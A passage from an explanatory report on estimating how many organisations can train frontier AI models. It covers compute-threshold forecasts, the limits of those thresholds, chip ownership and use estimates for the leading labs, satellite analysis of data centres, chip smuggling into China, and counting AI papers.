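These figures partly measure how often an organisation releases models. In 2025, xAI had about a quarter as many notable models as OpenAI, yet it carried out the largest known training run. The yearly totals are also provisional. The Index shows a fall from 98 models in 2024 to 95 in 2025, but it used a snapshot from February 2026, and a paper can take years to reach 1,000 citations. The small decline may disappear as Epoch adds older models.

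### Epoch's projection to 2030

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) uses this dataset to project how many notable models will exceed various thresholds. The calculation has six inputs and four steps.

1. Estimate the largest training run of each year from three inputs: the cost of its hardware, the computing speed that a dollar buys, and the length of the run. For the start of 2025, Epoch assumes hardware worth about $3 billion. At $36,000 per H100, the middle of its price range, this buys about 83,000 chips. Running for 100 days at 40 percent utilisation, they would do roughly 3 × 10^26 FLOP, which is reasonably close to Epoch's estimate for Grok-3.
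2. Work out how the other models compare with the largest. The fourth input is the historical distribution of training compute from 2010 to 2024, with each model expressed as a fraction of the largest run. The fifth is the number of models within a factor of ten of that run, and Epoch reshapes the top of the distribution to match it.
3. Project the total number of notable models released that year, the sixth input.
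4. Draw that many models at random from the distribution, count those above the threshold, and add them to the total from earlier years.

Epoch makes its scenarios by varying three of the inputs. The first three rows below are its assumptions for 2030, and the last two are the results.

| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware for the largest run | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
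| Notable models released in the year | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Models within a factor of ten of the largest | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Total above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 | about 10 | about 30 | about 80 |
| Total above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

The median scenario mostly continues past trends, with the largest run growing 4.6-fold a year. In the conservative scenario, companies finish the clusters they are already building and then stop spending more. The aggressive scenario depends on investors expecting AI to automate much of the economy soon.

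Epoch also checked whether the world could power all this training. It first assumed spending of $300 billion on the largest run in the median scenario and $2 trillion in the aggressive one, but lowered both figures because they implied too much electricity. The aggressive scenario still needs about 700 gigawatts for training in 2030, which roughly equals the highest estimate Epoch found for all AI data centres, including those used for other purposes. Epoch calls this "plausible but unlikely", so the scenario's figure of 528 is better read as an outer limit than as one of three equally likely results.

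In the first few years, the count depends heavily on how many developers stay close to the leader. By 2030, 10^26 FLOP is an ordinary amount of training compute for a notable model, so the total number of models and how compute is distributed among them matter more. The shape of that distribution is a weakness of the estimate, because using one year's pattern instead of another's can double the count.

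When Epoch tested its method on past data, its predictions of the number of new models were off by an average of five at two years ahead and 8.5 at five years ahead, across four thresholds. These tests extrapolated training compute directly, so they don't check the assumptions about investment.

### A forecast from the total supply of compute

Kumar and Manning, who published their forecast a month earlier, start instead with the compute available for all AI work, which they expect to grow about 4.1-fold a year. That rate is a weighted average of 3.4, from a detailed forecast, and 6.3, from past training runs, with three times as much weight on the lower figure. They admit the weighting is subjective.

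The forecast then assigns 40 percent of the compute supply in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028, to training models that developers release. The rest goes to inference, experiments and other uses. Next, the forecast splits the training compute among models by size. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest took 90 percent of it, and models ten to a hundred times smaller than the largest took 8.6 percent. Other years followed a similar pattern, which the forecast assumes will continue. Finally, it samples models in each size band until they use up the band's compute.

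For models above 10^26 FLOP, this gives a median total of 24 by the end of 2026, close to Epoch's 30. By the end of 2027 the median is 47, below Epoch's 80, partly because Kumar and Manning expect slower growth in compute and a smaller share for training from 2027. By the end of 2028 they expect 81 models above 10^26 FLOP (90 percent interval 45 to 148) and 165 above 10^25 (103 to 306).

Their count of models within a factor of ten of the largest run stays at about 15 a year. Counts at other relative thresholds are just as steady, with roughly seven new models a year within a factor of about 3 of the largest run and 21 or 22 within a factor of about 32.

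This steadiness comes largely from the method. Kumar and Manning assume much the same distribution around the largest run every year, so growth in total compute moves the whole distribution upwards without changing how many models are near the top. The actual number of models within one order of magnitude of the largest run has varied more. The dataset has seven in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023. Epoch's median scenario has fewer models near the frontier. The number grows by 11 percent a year to reach 11 in 2030, which implies six or seven in 2025.

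Kumar and Manning report that their 90 percent intervals contain every observed count from 2020 to 2023. But they had fitted the model to data from 2017 to 2023, so this is weaker support than it seems, and the model's forecasts have to be tested on later years.

### Checking the forecasts

The later years are hard to observe. Epoch's dedicated list of models above 10^25 FLOP had 24 entries for the end of 2024, 30 in April 2025 and 33 by mid-2025. In November 2026 it still had the same 33 models, from the same 12 developers. Two were above 10^26 FLOP: xAI's Grok-3 and, on a speculative estimate, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

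*Power & grid demand*, from a website about data centres, republishes the largest training runs from a copy of Epoch's wider database, which has newer models. The copy has 3,545 models, and three are above 10^26, namely xAI's Grok 4 and Grok 3 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5 was at 6.4 × 10^25 in the mid-2025 list and is now at about 4 × 10^26. Claude Opus 4 is missing, perhaps because Epoch revised its speculative estimate for the model or because the website left such estimates out. The developers above 10^26 have therefore changed from xAI and Anthropic to xAI and OpenAI, mainly because the estimates changed.

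The same table has four models above 10^25 that are not among the 33: Grok 4, GPT-5, a Llama-based model from Nvidia, and Composer 2.5 from the code editor company Cursor. Cursor would be a thirteenth developer if Composer 2.5 counts as a separate training run.

| Total number of models | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Manning, end of 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
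| Kumar and Manning, end of 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| Epoch AI, start of 2027 | – | about 30 (10–80 across scenarios) |
| Known from Epoch's list | 33, from 12 developers | 2, from 2 developers |
| Known from the later copy | up to 4 more | 3, from 2 developers |

The known total above 10^26 is far below both forecasts for the end of 2026, and even below Epoch's conservative scenario, but this doesn't show that the forecasts were wrong. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the compute of frontier language models is growing fivefold a year. Yet in September Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. At that rate of growth, a run of more than 2 × 10^27 FLOP should have followed within a year.

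Developers have the hardware for larger runs. The largest known data centre has a capacity of 1.5 million H100e, enough to repeat Grok 4's training in about ten days at 40 percent utilisation. It is more likely that outsiders can no longer see the largest runs than that nobody has carried out one larger than Grok 4's. Some of the shortfall may still be real, since developers can use the extra compute for experiments, inference and further training of existing models. Public data aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

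### Where the method breaks down

The most immediate problem is that developers are disclosing less. Stanford HAI's AI Index found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times for several of their most resource-intensive models. The two main formulas for estimating training compute need these figures, although the Index says that compute "can be estimated independently". Without them, estimators often have only test scores and informed guesses about hardware. Epoch can add a new model to its database within two weeks and still not know how much compute was used to train it.

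Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and the developer reinforces the attempts that succeed, makes the guesses harder. Epoch AI describes training for reasoning as a highly important way to scale up models. The formula based on parameters and tokens works well for initial training on text, but an outsider seldom knows how many attempts a model made afterwards. The merging rule treats R1 as part of V3, which is sensible if the added training was small, but a company could in future use more compute for reinforcement learning than the original developer used for the base model. The guidelines for the EU AI Act deal with this by treating a modified model as new if the change took more than a third of the original compute.

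Reasoning models also use more compute while they answer. This raises their scores without adding to their training compute, so Epoch AI did not use scores to estimate the training compute of o1, o3 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5 as OpenAI's leading model, but Epoch estimates that its training took about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, less than a sixth of the figure for GPT-4.5. A count of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP therefore includes GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5, even though GPT-5 is the better model.

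Distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one, is another way to stay below a threshold. Suppose a developer trains a model with 30 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens written by a much larger model. The formula gives 9 × 10^23 FLOP, however much compute went into the larger model. If someone else owns the larger model, the developer may get a strong model without ever doing a large training run.

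Better methods also reduce the compute needed for a given level of capability, by a factor of between 1.8 and 5.3 each year according to estimates cited by Epoch AI. Over three years, that compounds to a factor of between 6 and about 150, so a capability that took 10^25 FLOP at the start would then take between 1.7 × 10^24 and 7 × 10^22 FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, for example, used roughly a twelfth of the compute that Epoch estimates for GPT-4o, and *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* reports that it came within about ten points of GPT-4o on a broad quality index.

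A fixed threshold therefore goes out of date in two ways. As budgets grow, more models exceed it, including many that are no longer near the frontier, while more efficient training lets capable models stay under it. The list of 12 developers already has both problems. It includes Aramco and Inflection, neither of which is a leading contender today, and omits DeepSeek and Alibaba. Raising the threshold would remove some of the developers that have fallen behind but would not add DeepSeek. Lowering it to 10^24 would include DeepSeek-V3, along with many models that don't need close tracking.

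Different kinds of models also need very different amounts of training compute. Epoch AI found no image generator trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and Stable Diffusion 3 used less than a hundredth of that. The count could therefore leave out the world's leading image-generation company.

### Why compute is still useful

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) accepts most of these criticisms and recommends against using training compute alone, but suggests that compute may be the most attractive of the measures based on a model's cost. Developers can calculate it by established methods and estimate it before training begins, and data centre operators may be able to verify it. Test scores are available only once there is a model to test, which may be too late for a regulator that wants to check a developer's precautions first.

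Compute is also hard to fake. A company can stop using the word AGI, or tune a model to do well on a popular test, but it can't do 10^26 operations without a great many chips. Hiding a run from the public is much easier, as the frozen list of 33 suggests. The argument for counting by compute is therefore stronger for a government that can demand records from developers and data centres than for a researcher who depends on what companies choose to publish.

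Even a researcher without such records can use the hardware formula to see who could do a run. At 40 percent utilisation, finishing 10^26 FLOP in 100 days takes about 29,000 H100s, so the researcher can rule out a company with access to only a few thousand for now, whatever it says about its plans. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes only about 2,900 H100s, which excludes far fewer organisations. *Power & grid demand* lists more than 20 clusters with capacity equivalent to at least 8,000 H100s, and some of their owners rent the chips to other companies instead of training models themselves.

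## Estimating who owns and who uses AI chips

Researchers estimate which organisations have enough chips for a large training run by tracing chips from the companies that make them to the developers that use them. They divide chip companies' reported revenue by average prices to estimate how many chips were sold. They then infer who bought the chips from analysts' estimates and company statements, and who uses them from power figures, spending and contracts. Epoch AI publishes a dataset for each step, called AI Chip Sales, AI Chip Owners and AI Chip Users. AI Chip Users is the most useful for counting developers but also the least certain.

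By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold about 20 million H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Fewer were running, because a chip company records a sale when it delivers the hardware, often to a firm that builds servers, and the finished servers still have to be installed in a data centre. About 16 million H100e were operating by then if getting from sale to installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six.

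All these totals are based on each chip's peak speed with 8-bit numbers. For example, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts one of Google's TPUv7 chips as about 2.3 H100e. Peak speeds come from data sheets, so a chip that performs poorly in practice will look more powerful than it is.

### Why owners and users differ

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips. *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026) describes OpenAI's approach as "partnering rather than owning". In 2026, OpenAI rented mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Anthropic relied on Amazon and Google in 2025, then added CoreWeave and SpaceX. A list of the biggest chip owners would include Oracle, which mostly supplies cloud customers, but leave out OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers.

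Chip ownership overstates how much compute Google and Meta use to develop frontier AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owned around 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, more than any other company. But Google rents many of its chips to other companies, including Anthropic, and uses others for search, advertising and translation. Meta uses a large part of its fleet to choose which posts and adverts to show people. Counting all of Google's chips as Google DeepMind's would give it almost three times as much compute as OpenAI, although the two probably had similar amounts.

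Rental deals can also quickly change who uses a data centre's chips. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with over 220,000 Nvidia chips, from SpaceX, which owns the rival lab xAI. Epoch AI's table of record-breaking data centres lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1 in rows dated 2024 and 2025, when xAI was still using it. The "user" column evidently gives the present user, so it can't be used to track past users.

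### Dividing the chips among owners

Some chips are easy to assign to an owner. Epoch credits Google's TPUs to Google and Amazon's Trainium chips to Amazon, because neither company had sold them to outsiders in significant numbers by the end of 2025. It puts Huawei's chips in a "China" category without dividing them among companies.

Nvidia's chips are harder to assign to owners and make up most of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip ownership begins with Nvidia's statements to investors. For much of 2025, Nvidia said that large cloud providers accounted for about half of its data centre revenue. Epoch takes these providers to be Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. Bloomberg's analysts estimated that Microsoft accounted for 19 percent of Nvidia's total revenue, and the research firm Omdia estimated that Microsoft bought 485,000 Nvidia AI chips in 2024, against Meta's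 224,000. Data centre products bring in about 88 percent of Nvidia's revenue, so a company's share of data centre revenue is a little higher than its share of total revenue.

Epoch then adjusts the shares to fit the remaining evidence. The 2024 estimates gave Meta about 11 percent of Nvidia's data centre revenue. If that share had stayed constant, Meta would have spent a smaller proportion of its capital budget on Nvidia in 2025, which is unlikely given how fast it was expanding its AI data centres. Epoch therefore raised Meta's share to about 13 percent. It also raised the shares of Amazon, Google and Oracle, because the four cloud providers had to add up to roughly half. This method is sensible, but it starts from analysts' figures that are mostly from 2024, and Nvidia shipped almost three times as much compute in 2025.

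One correction remains, because large buyers get a discount and so receive more chips for each dollar. If they account for a fraction *h* of the market and pay a fraction *d* less than everyone else, the number of chips they get per dollar, relative to the market average, is:

(1 − *hd*) ÷ (1 − *d*)

If *h* is 50 percent and *d* is between 5 and 10 percent, this comes to between 1.03 and 1.06. Meta's 13 percent of revenue would then correspond to 13.3 to 13.7 percent of the chips.

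The evidence for CoreWeave is much better. It is the largest "neocloud", a company whose main business is renting out AI chips. CoreWeave told investors that it had 250,000 chips drawing 360 megawatts (MW) at the end of 2024, and 850 MW of capacity a year later. Epoch AI used the added power and the types of chip Nvidia was selling to estimate that CoreWeave was running about 781,000 H100e at the end of 2025. At typical rental prices, this fleet would have earned $4.93 billion that year, which is close to CoreWeave's actual revenue of $5.1 billion.

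Roughly a quarter of Nvidia's compute falls into a category called "Other". It contains dozens of smaller neoclouds, projects that foreign governments promote but companies usually own, and firms such as Tesla, which reported 120,000 H100e for AI training. Nvidia had sold over 13 million H100e by the end of 2025, so "Other" holds more than 3 million, enough for about a hundred simultaneous 100-day training runs of 10^26 FLOP. Much of it probably belongs to small owners who rent it out, so its size doesn't imply that there are a hundred hidden developers. But a well-funded developer that avoided the big cloud companies could be in this category without anyone noticing.

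### OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e

OpenAI is the only frontier lab that has directly published its computing capacity over several years. Friar, its chief financial officer, gave figures of 0.2 gigawatts (GW) for 2023, 0.6 GW for 2024 and about 1.9 GW for 2025. Friar didn't say whether these figures were for IT power, which runs a data centre's servers and network equipment, or total power, which also covers cooling and electrical losses.

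Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives a 90 percent probability that OpenAI's figure refers to IT power. If it doesn't, the figure must be divided by a number between 1.1 and 1.7. Epoch represents each uncertain quantity as a range of values, draws from all the ranges many times, and reports the median and the middle 90 percent of the results.

| Quantity at the end of 2025 | Median | 90% interval |
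|---|---|---|
| Power that OpenAI disclosed | 1,900 MW | fixed |
| Adjustment for rounding | 0 MW | −34 to +34 MW |
| Factor for IT or total power | 0.99 | 0.73–1.05 |
| Factor for errors in OpenAI's figure | 1.04 | 0.90–1.20 |
| Resulting IT power | 1,950 MW | 1,441–2,291 MW |
| OpenAI's compute | 1.74 million H100e | 1.25–2.19 million |

The last step, from power to compute, depends on which chips OpenAI had. Epoch assumes they were nearly all Nvidia's and that each year's additions had the same mix of chips that Nvidia was selling outside China, after a delay of between half a quarter and two quarters. It divides the power among the chip types according to how much each type draws in total. If Nvidia sold equal numbers of a 1,500-watt chip and a 1,000-watt chip, 60% of the power would go to the 1,500-watt chips.

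An H100 needs about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and other IT equipment. A chip in one of Nvidia's newer GB200 servers needs about 2,090 watts but can do the work of 2.53 H100s. OpenAI's 1,950 MW would have powered 1.34 million H100e if it had used only H100s, or 2.36 million if it had used only GB200s. The estimate of 1.74 million reflects a mixture of the two generations.

Epoch AI made another estimate based on OpenAI's cloud computing spending, which was reportedly $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Epoch estimated the rate of spending at the end of 2025 and divided it by the rental price of chips, which gave 1.64 million H100e, with an interval of 1.14 to 2.41 million. If spending rose smoothly, it had reached about $24 billion a year by December, so the estimate implies a rental price of about $1.70 per H100e-hour, which is plausible for long contracts.

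The two methods use different inputs, so their agreement to within 6 percent is reassuring. The spending estimate is also evidence against reading 1.9 GW as total power, which would put OpenAI at just over 1 million H100e. The estimates for the end of 2024 are further apart, at 506,000 H100e from spending and 384,000 from power, so part of the close agreement for 2025 may be luck.

Both figures probably exclude the chips Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models for its own customers. Including them could raise the total by up to a quarter. OpenAI earned money from these chips but couldn't have switched them to research, so leaving them out makes sense for a count of developers.

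### Anthropic's compute, according to OpenAI

Anthropic had published nothing comparable for 2025. The main figure for that year, 1.4 GW, comes from a memo that OpenAI sent to its investors in April 2026, as reported in Kim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and OpenAI was arguing that its computing capacity gave it a lasting lead, according to Quartz (2026). OpenAI therefore had an obvious reason to choose a low number for Anthropic.

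Epoch AI allows for this with a wide range of 1.0 to 1.9 GW. It also has to guess how much of the power went to Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which provide about 754 H100e per MW, compared with 977 for Anthropic's Nvidia and Google chips. If Trainium2 used 52 percent of the power, the average is about 865 H100e per MW and the total is 1.19 million H100e. This guess affects the estimate less than the memo does, since raising Trainium2's share from 20 to 80 percent lowers the total only from 1.3 to 1.11 million.

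Anthropic's reported spending suggests a lower figure. It spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, 42 percent as much as OpenAI, although the memo puts its power at 74 percent of OpenAI's. If Anthropic paid the price per H100e implied by OpenAI's spending, it would have had only about 0.7 million H100e. That estimate could be too low if Anthropic's chips were cheaper or if it added many of them late in the year.

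Evidence from data centres favours the higher figure. An Amazon campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, had about 470,000 H100e of Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, and Anthropic was probably the main user of a smaller Amazon site in Mississippi. Together, the two sites suggest 500,000 to 700,000 H100e, not counting the Nvidia and Google chips that Anthropic rented elsewhere. A total near 1 million or somewhat above seems right, but the evidence is too imprecise to support a figure as exact as 1.19 million.

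### The other three labs

Epoch AI estimates Google DeepMind's share of computing mostly by dividing up Google's chips. It estimates that 3.42 million of the 5 million H100e that Google owned were operating. Google's chief financial officer said that about half of the company's machine learning computing went to Google Cloud, which includes businesses' use of DeepMind's Gemini models. Epoch guesses that DeepMind accounted for 35 percent of the cloud half and 57 percent of the other half. This gives DeepMind 46 percent of the operating chips, or 1.58 million H100e.

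Meta owned about 2.31 million H100e, of which around 1.72 million were operating. Epoch assigns about half of these to Meta Superintelligence Labs, mainly because industry analysts thought the split was roughly even. Some gave their estimate in passing on a podcast. Epoch fairly describes its own range as "vibe-sy".

SpaceXAI is the easiest to estimate because it mainly used two data centres that its owner has described in detail. Those data centres had at least 554,000 H100e at the end of 2025. Epoch gives a one-in-three chance that part of another group of 110,000 chips was also running, and adds a small amount for rented chips and other sites.

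| Lab | Median, end of 2025 (H100e) | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Its own power figures |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's fleet and a guess at DeepMind's share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | OpenAI's memo, with checks |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's fleet and a guess at the lab's share |
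| SpaceXAI | 0.64 million | 0.59–0.79 million | Known data centres |

When Epoch AI launched the dataset in September 2026, its estimate for SpaceXAI was 615,000. It has since raised this to 635,000.

### Which rankings the estimates support

The data are too uncertain to show whether OpenAI or Google DeepMind had more compute. A rough calculation, assuming independent errors and a lognormal distribution for each estimate, gives about a 60 percent chance that OpenAI was ahead. On the same assumptions, there is about a 90 percent chance that OpenAI was ahead of Anthropic, and the same chance that Meta was ahead of SpaceXAI. The chance that Anthropic was ahead of Meta is only about two in three.

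Epoch AI is more confident about one of these comparisons and says that Anthropic was "almost certainly" well behind OpenAI, although the two companies' intervals overlap. This is reasonable because the errors in the two estimates are correlated. If Epoch has misjudged how much compute a megawatt of Nvidia chips provides, both estimates move in the same direction. OpenAI also spent far more on computing and had raised about 50 percent more money in 2025.

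The order of the five labs hardly matters for a count of developers, because each could have done a 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP with a small part of its chips. Such a run needs about 29,000 H100s, and even the low end of SpaceXAI's interval is 20 times that number.

The number five is less well supported. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) starts with the largest American developers, partly because its researchers know the American industry best. They believe these five had the most compute, but have not yet estimated any Chinese lab's compute. Microsoft and Amazon also have AI labs, and Epoch AI doesn't know how much of the two companies' very large chip fleets those labs use.

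The figures were also nine months old when published. By the middle of 2026, SpaceX's two large data centres had grown to about 1.4 million H100e, of which perhaps 1.1 million remained for SpaceXAI after the deal with Anthropic. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. The ranking could well be different at the end of 2026.

### Checking from the air

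Large data centres are hard to hide, so researchers can check company figures against the buildings. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data centre database describes the features of an AI data centre to look for in satellite images: a lot of cooling equipment on the roof or around the walls, rows of backup diesel generators, and a nearby electrical substation. Warehouses and factories rarely have all of these.

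Almost all the power that chips use turns into heat, so the cooling equipment shows roughly how much power the building can use. Epoch estimates the capacity of a cooling unit from its type, its size and the number and width of its fans, and then calculates:

IT power = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other equipment, such as lights and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. The flow of cooling water listed in a permit converts to almost exactly the same figure. Results are usually rougher than this, and Epoch expects four in five of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth.

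Local permits provide further evidence. A company usually needs an air quality permit for its diesel generators, and the application may include their number and power as well as site plans. Epoch estimated the total power of each building at OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, at 147 MW, based on six sources with figures ranging from 139 to 190 MW.

These estimates are sometimes wrong. Epoch first estimated 1.5 GW for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, far too much for a building of that size, because it mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, yet one can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips. Outsiders would also find it difficult to repeat the work. As the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out, Epoch's public method does not explain in detail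 how to analyse the images, and the research firm SemiAnalysis sells its model instead of publishing it.

In December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46 percent of the world's operating AI compute, with an interval of 30 to 79 percent. The database tends to miss sites under 100 MW. A photograph of a building's roof also doesn't show who is using the chips inside. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) lists Google DeepMind as a "speculative" user of the site, even though Google owns it.

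### Huawei's data centre at Horinger

Satellite images are especially useful in China, where companies and local authorities publish less. In November 2026, *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimated the capacity of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. Those in the north zone have far fewer cooling towers, so Cottier and Bye excluded them as unlikely to contain powerful AI chips. Four buildings in the other zones appeared complete, and their cooling equipment implied 286 MW of IT power.

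Cottier and Bye then looked for signs that the buildings were running. One image showed what looked like water vapour above a cooling tower. In another, some of the fans had coloured "ghosts", which appear when a fan is moving as the satellite takes the picture. Three of the buildings were operating by August 2026. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) attributes 170 MW to these three, because reports suggested that only about 76 percent of the area's server racks were in use. Epoch AI expects the fourth to open in December.

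The images don't show which chips are inside, so Cottier and Bye inferred them from what Huawei was selling four months before each building opened. They estimated about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. A 910C counts as roughly 0.76 H100e. The estimated total is 81,000 H100e (interval 36,000 to 141,000), which is about 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2.

Horinger provides about 480 H100e per megawatt, compared with about 890 in the estimate for OpenAI. An analyst who converted Chinese power figures at the American rate would therefore nearly double the compute estimate. Horinger is still big enough to matter to a regulator with a fixed threshold. Even at the low estimate of 36,000 H100e, it could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days if one developer used the whole site and the chips ran at 40 percent of peak speed. Cottier and Bye think the campus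 probably serves many users, but they don't name any.

### Smuggled chips and foreign clouds

Chinese companies had legally acquired just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute by the end of 2025, or roughly 1 million H100 equivalents. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought in another 660,000, in breach of US export controls. The uncertainty interval for that estimate runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, so smuggled compute could exceed the legal total.

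Epoch estimated this number from both ends of the smuggling route. On the export side, it added up the chips that indictments and news reports described as diverted or missing, for a total of about 282,000 H100e. Two cases, involving employees of the server company Supermicro and the Singaporean cloud firm Megaspeed, made up almost 90 percent of this. Epoch lowered the total to account for doubtful allegations and for chips that may never have reached China, then scaled it up on the assumption that investigators had found about a quarter of the trade. The median estimate was 530,000 H100e.

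On the Chinese side, it multiplied the number of dealers by the number of chips each sold and added an allowance for buyers who arranged their own imports, which gave a total of about 700,000. The dealer figures build on earlier work by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for banned chips on three Chinese marketplaces, implying a stock of around 100,000 H100s, but described the data as patchy and probably unreliable.

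The combined interval is narrower than either of the two behind it, but it overstates how certain the estimate is. The two estimates share some cases, and nobody knows what fraction of smuggling investigators discover, which Epoch puts at 10 to 80 percent. Customs data offer some independent support for large-scale smuggling. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

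Chinese developers can also rent advanced chips in other countries, which US rules generally allow. ByteDance, for example, is a cloud customer of Oracle. An ownership dataset counts those chips as Oracle's, and an estimate of compute inside China leaves them out, so a developer could train a large model abroad without appearing as a user in either. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't know how China uses this compute unless cloud companies have to identify their customers.

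The result is an uncertain estimate of China's total number of AI chips, with almost no information about how they are divided among Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and other developers. Meituan has said that it trained a model on more than 50,000 Chinese chips, which is more than most of the others have disclosed, though job postings sometimes reveal a company's chip plans. Dividing the total evenly would be a mistake because one developer could have many times as much compute as another.

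### Research or customers?

Even an exact count of a lab's chips would not show how many it could use for training. OpenAI split its chips roughly evenly between research and serving customers, which left about 870,000 H100e for research at the end of 2025. Anthropic would have matched that if it had put 73 percent of its chips into research. Epoch AI reports that research and training used most of Anthropic's computing budget in 2025, but the exact share isn't public. The two labs may therefore have been much closer in research compute than in total compute.

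According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used most of its research compute in 2024 for experiments rather than the final training runs of the models it released. A lab can move chips from experiments to a large training run within weeks. It can also move chips that serve customers, but that would slow its products or lose it sales.

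## Counting by papers and patents

Scientific papers and patents are public, go back decades and usually name an employer or owner. Researchers can use them to compare thousands of organisations, including Chinese companies whose chips outsiders can't count. They have to decide which records are about AI, match them to organisations and add them up, and their choices at each step can change the ranking. Even a perfect count would only show who publishes, rather than who trains the largest models.

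### Deciding which papers are about AI

The simplest method is a keyword search. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) looked for papers on generative AI by searching titles and abstracts for terms such as "language model", "GPT", "BERT" and "transformer".

Another method relies on subject codes. One definition in *Quantifying the Benefit of Artificial Intelligence for Scientific Research* (2023) counts every paper in four categories of arXiv, the site where most AI researchers post their papers first. This misses AI work filed under other subjects, so *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020) starts from the core categories, finds the terms that are unusually common there, and adds papers from other categories that use those terms.

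Citations can also reveal a paper's subject. *When AI Classifies* (2026) finds AI papers partly by searching keywords that a database generated from each paper's references, so a paper can qualify without using an AI term itself.

A classifier is a program that uses many clues at once to classify a paper as AI or not. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) used one from the publisher Elsevier, which had a list of about 800 AI terms and gave a paper five points for each core term, three for each medium term and one for each weak term. Stanford HAI now uses a program that compares titles and abstracts with 15,000 computer science topics and matches related meanings as well as exact words.

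Widening a query raises coverage but usually lowers precision. Suppose a database contains 100 papers on language models:

| Query | Papers found | Correct | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "large language model" | 50 | 48 | 48% | 96% |
| Adding "GPT" and "BERT" | 85 | 75 | 75% | 88% |
| Adding "transformer" | 150 | 90 | 90% | 60% |

The last term finds 15 more correct papers and 50 wrong ones, some of them about the transformers in electricity grids.

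Real keyword queries can miss many papers. *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* (2025) compared keywords with a language model given the full text of about 121,500 papers. The keywords picked out 10,946 papers. The model picked out 8,692 of the same papers, plus 5,312 that the keywords had missed. If the model was right every time, the keywords had a precision of 79 percent and a coverage of 62 percent. Combining methods can help. The combined method in Lu (2023), *An Ensemble Approach for Research Article Identification*, scored 0.15 higher than a search-term method on F1, which combines precision and coverage on a scale from 0 to 1.

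Published totals therefore differ widely. For 2024, Digital Science's *New report shows China dominates in AI research* (2025) gives 60,000 AI publications worldwide, while Stanford HAI counts about 258,000 in computer science alone. Yicai Global's *China Dominates Global AI Research in 2024 for Seventh Year Running* (2025) reports 273,900 from China, or 29 percent of the total, which implies about 944,000 worldwide. That is almost 16 times Digital Science's figure, presumably because the larger count includes far more papers that apply AI to other subjects.

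### Matching papers to organisations

Epoch AI ran into most of the problems with company names when it ranked industry research in *Who is leading in AI?* (Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen, 2023). The ranking used OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research that Stanford HAI also uses. OpenAlex labelled 81 works as OpenAI's, but authors gave OpenAI as an affiliation on 236. It filed papers from SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, under "Group Sense". It did not link the GPT-3 paper to OpenAI. It also credited OpenAI with a 2017 reprint of a famous earlier paper, cited 18,199 times in the reprinted version, because one of the authors had since joined the company.

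Cottier and colleagues removed the reprint and added 82 OpenAI papers by hand, which doubled the company's total to 163. They also found that 14 percent of the works on their initial list were duplicates, often the same paper on several websites. OpenAlex recorded about half as many citations as a rival database, Semantic Scholar, but less than a quarter as many for OpenAI, so the errors were worst for one of the most important developers.

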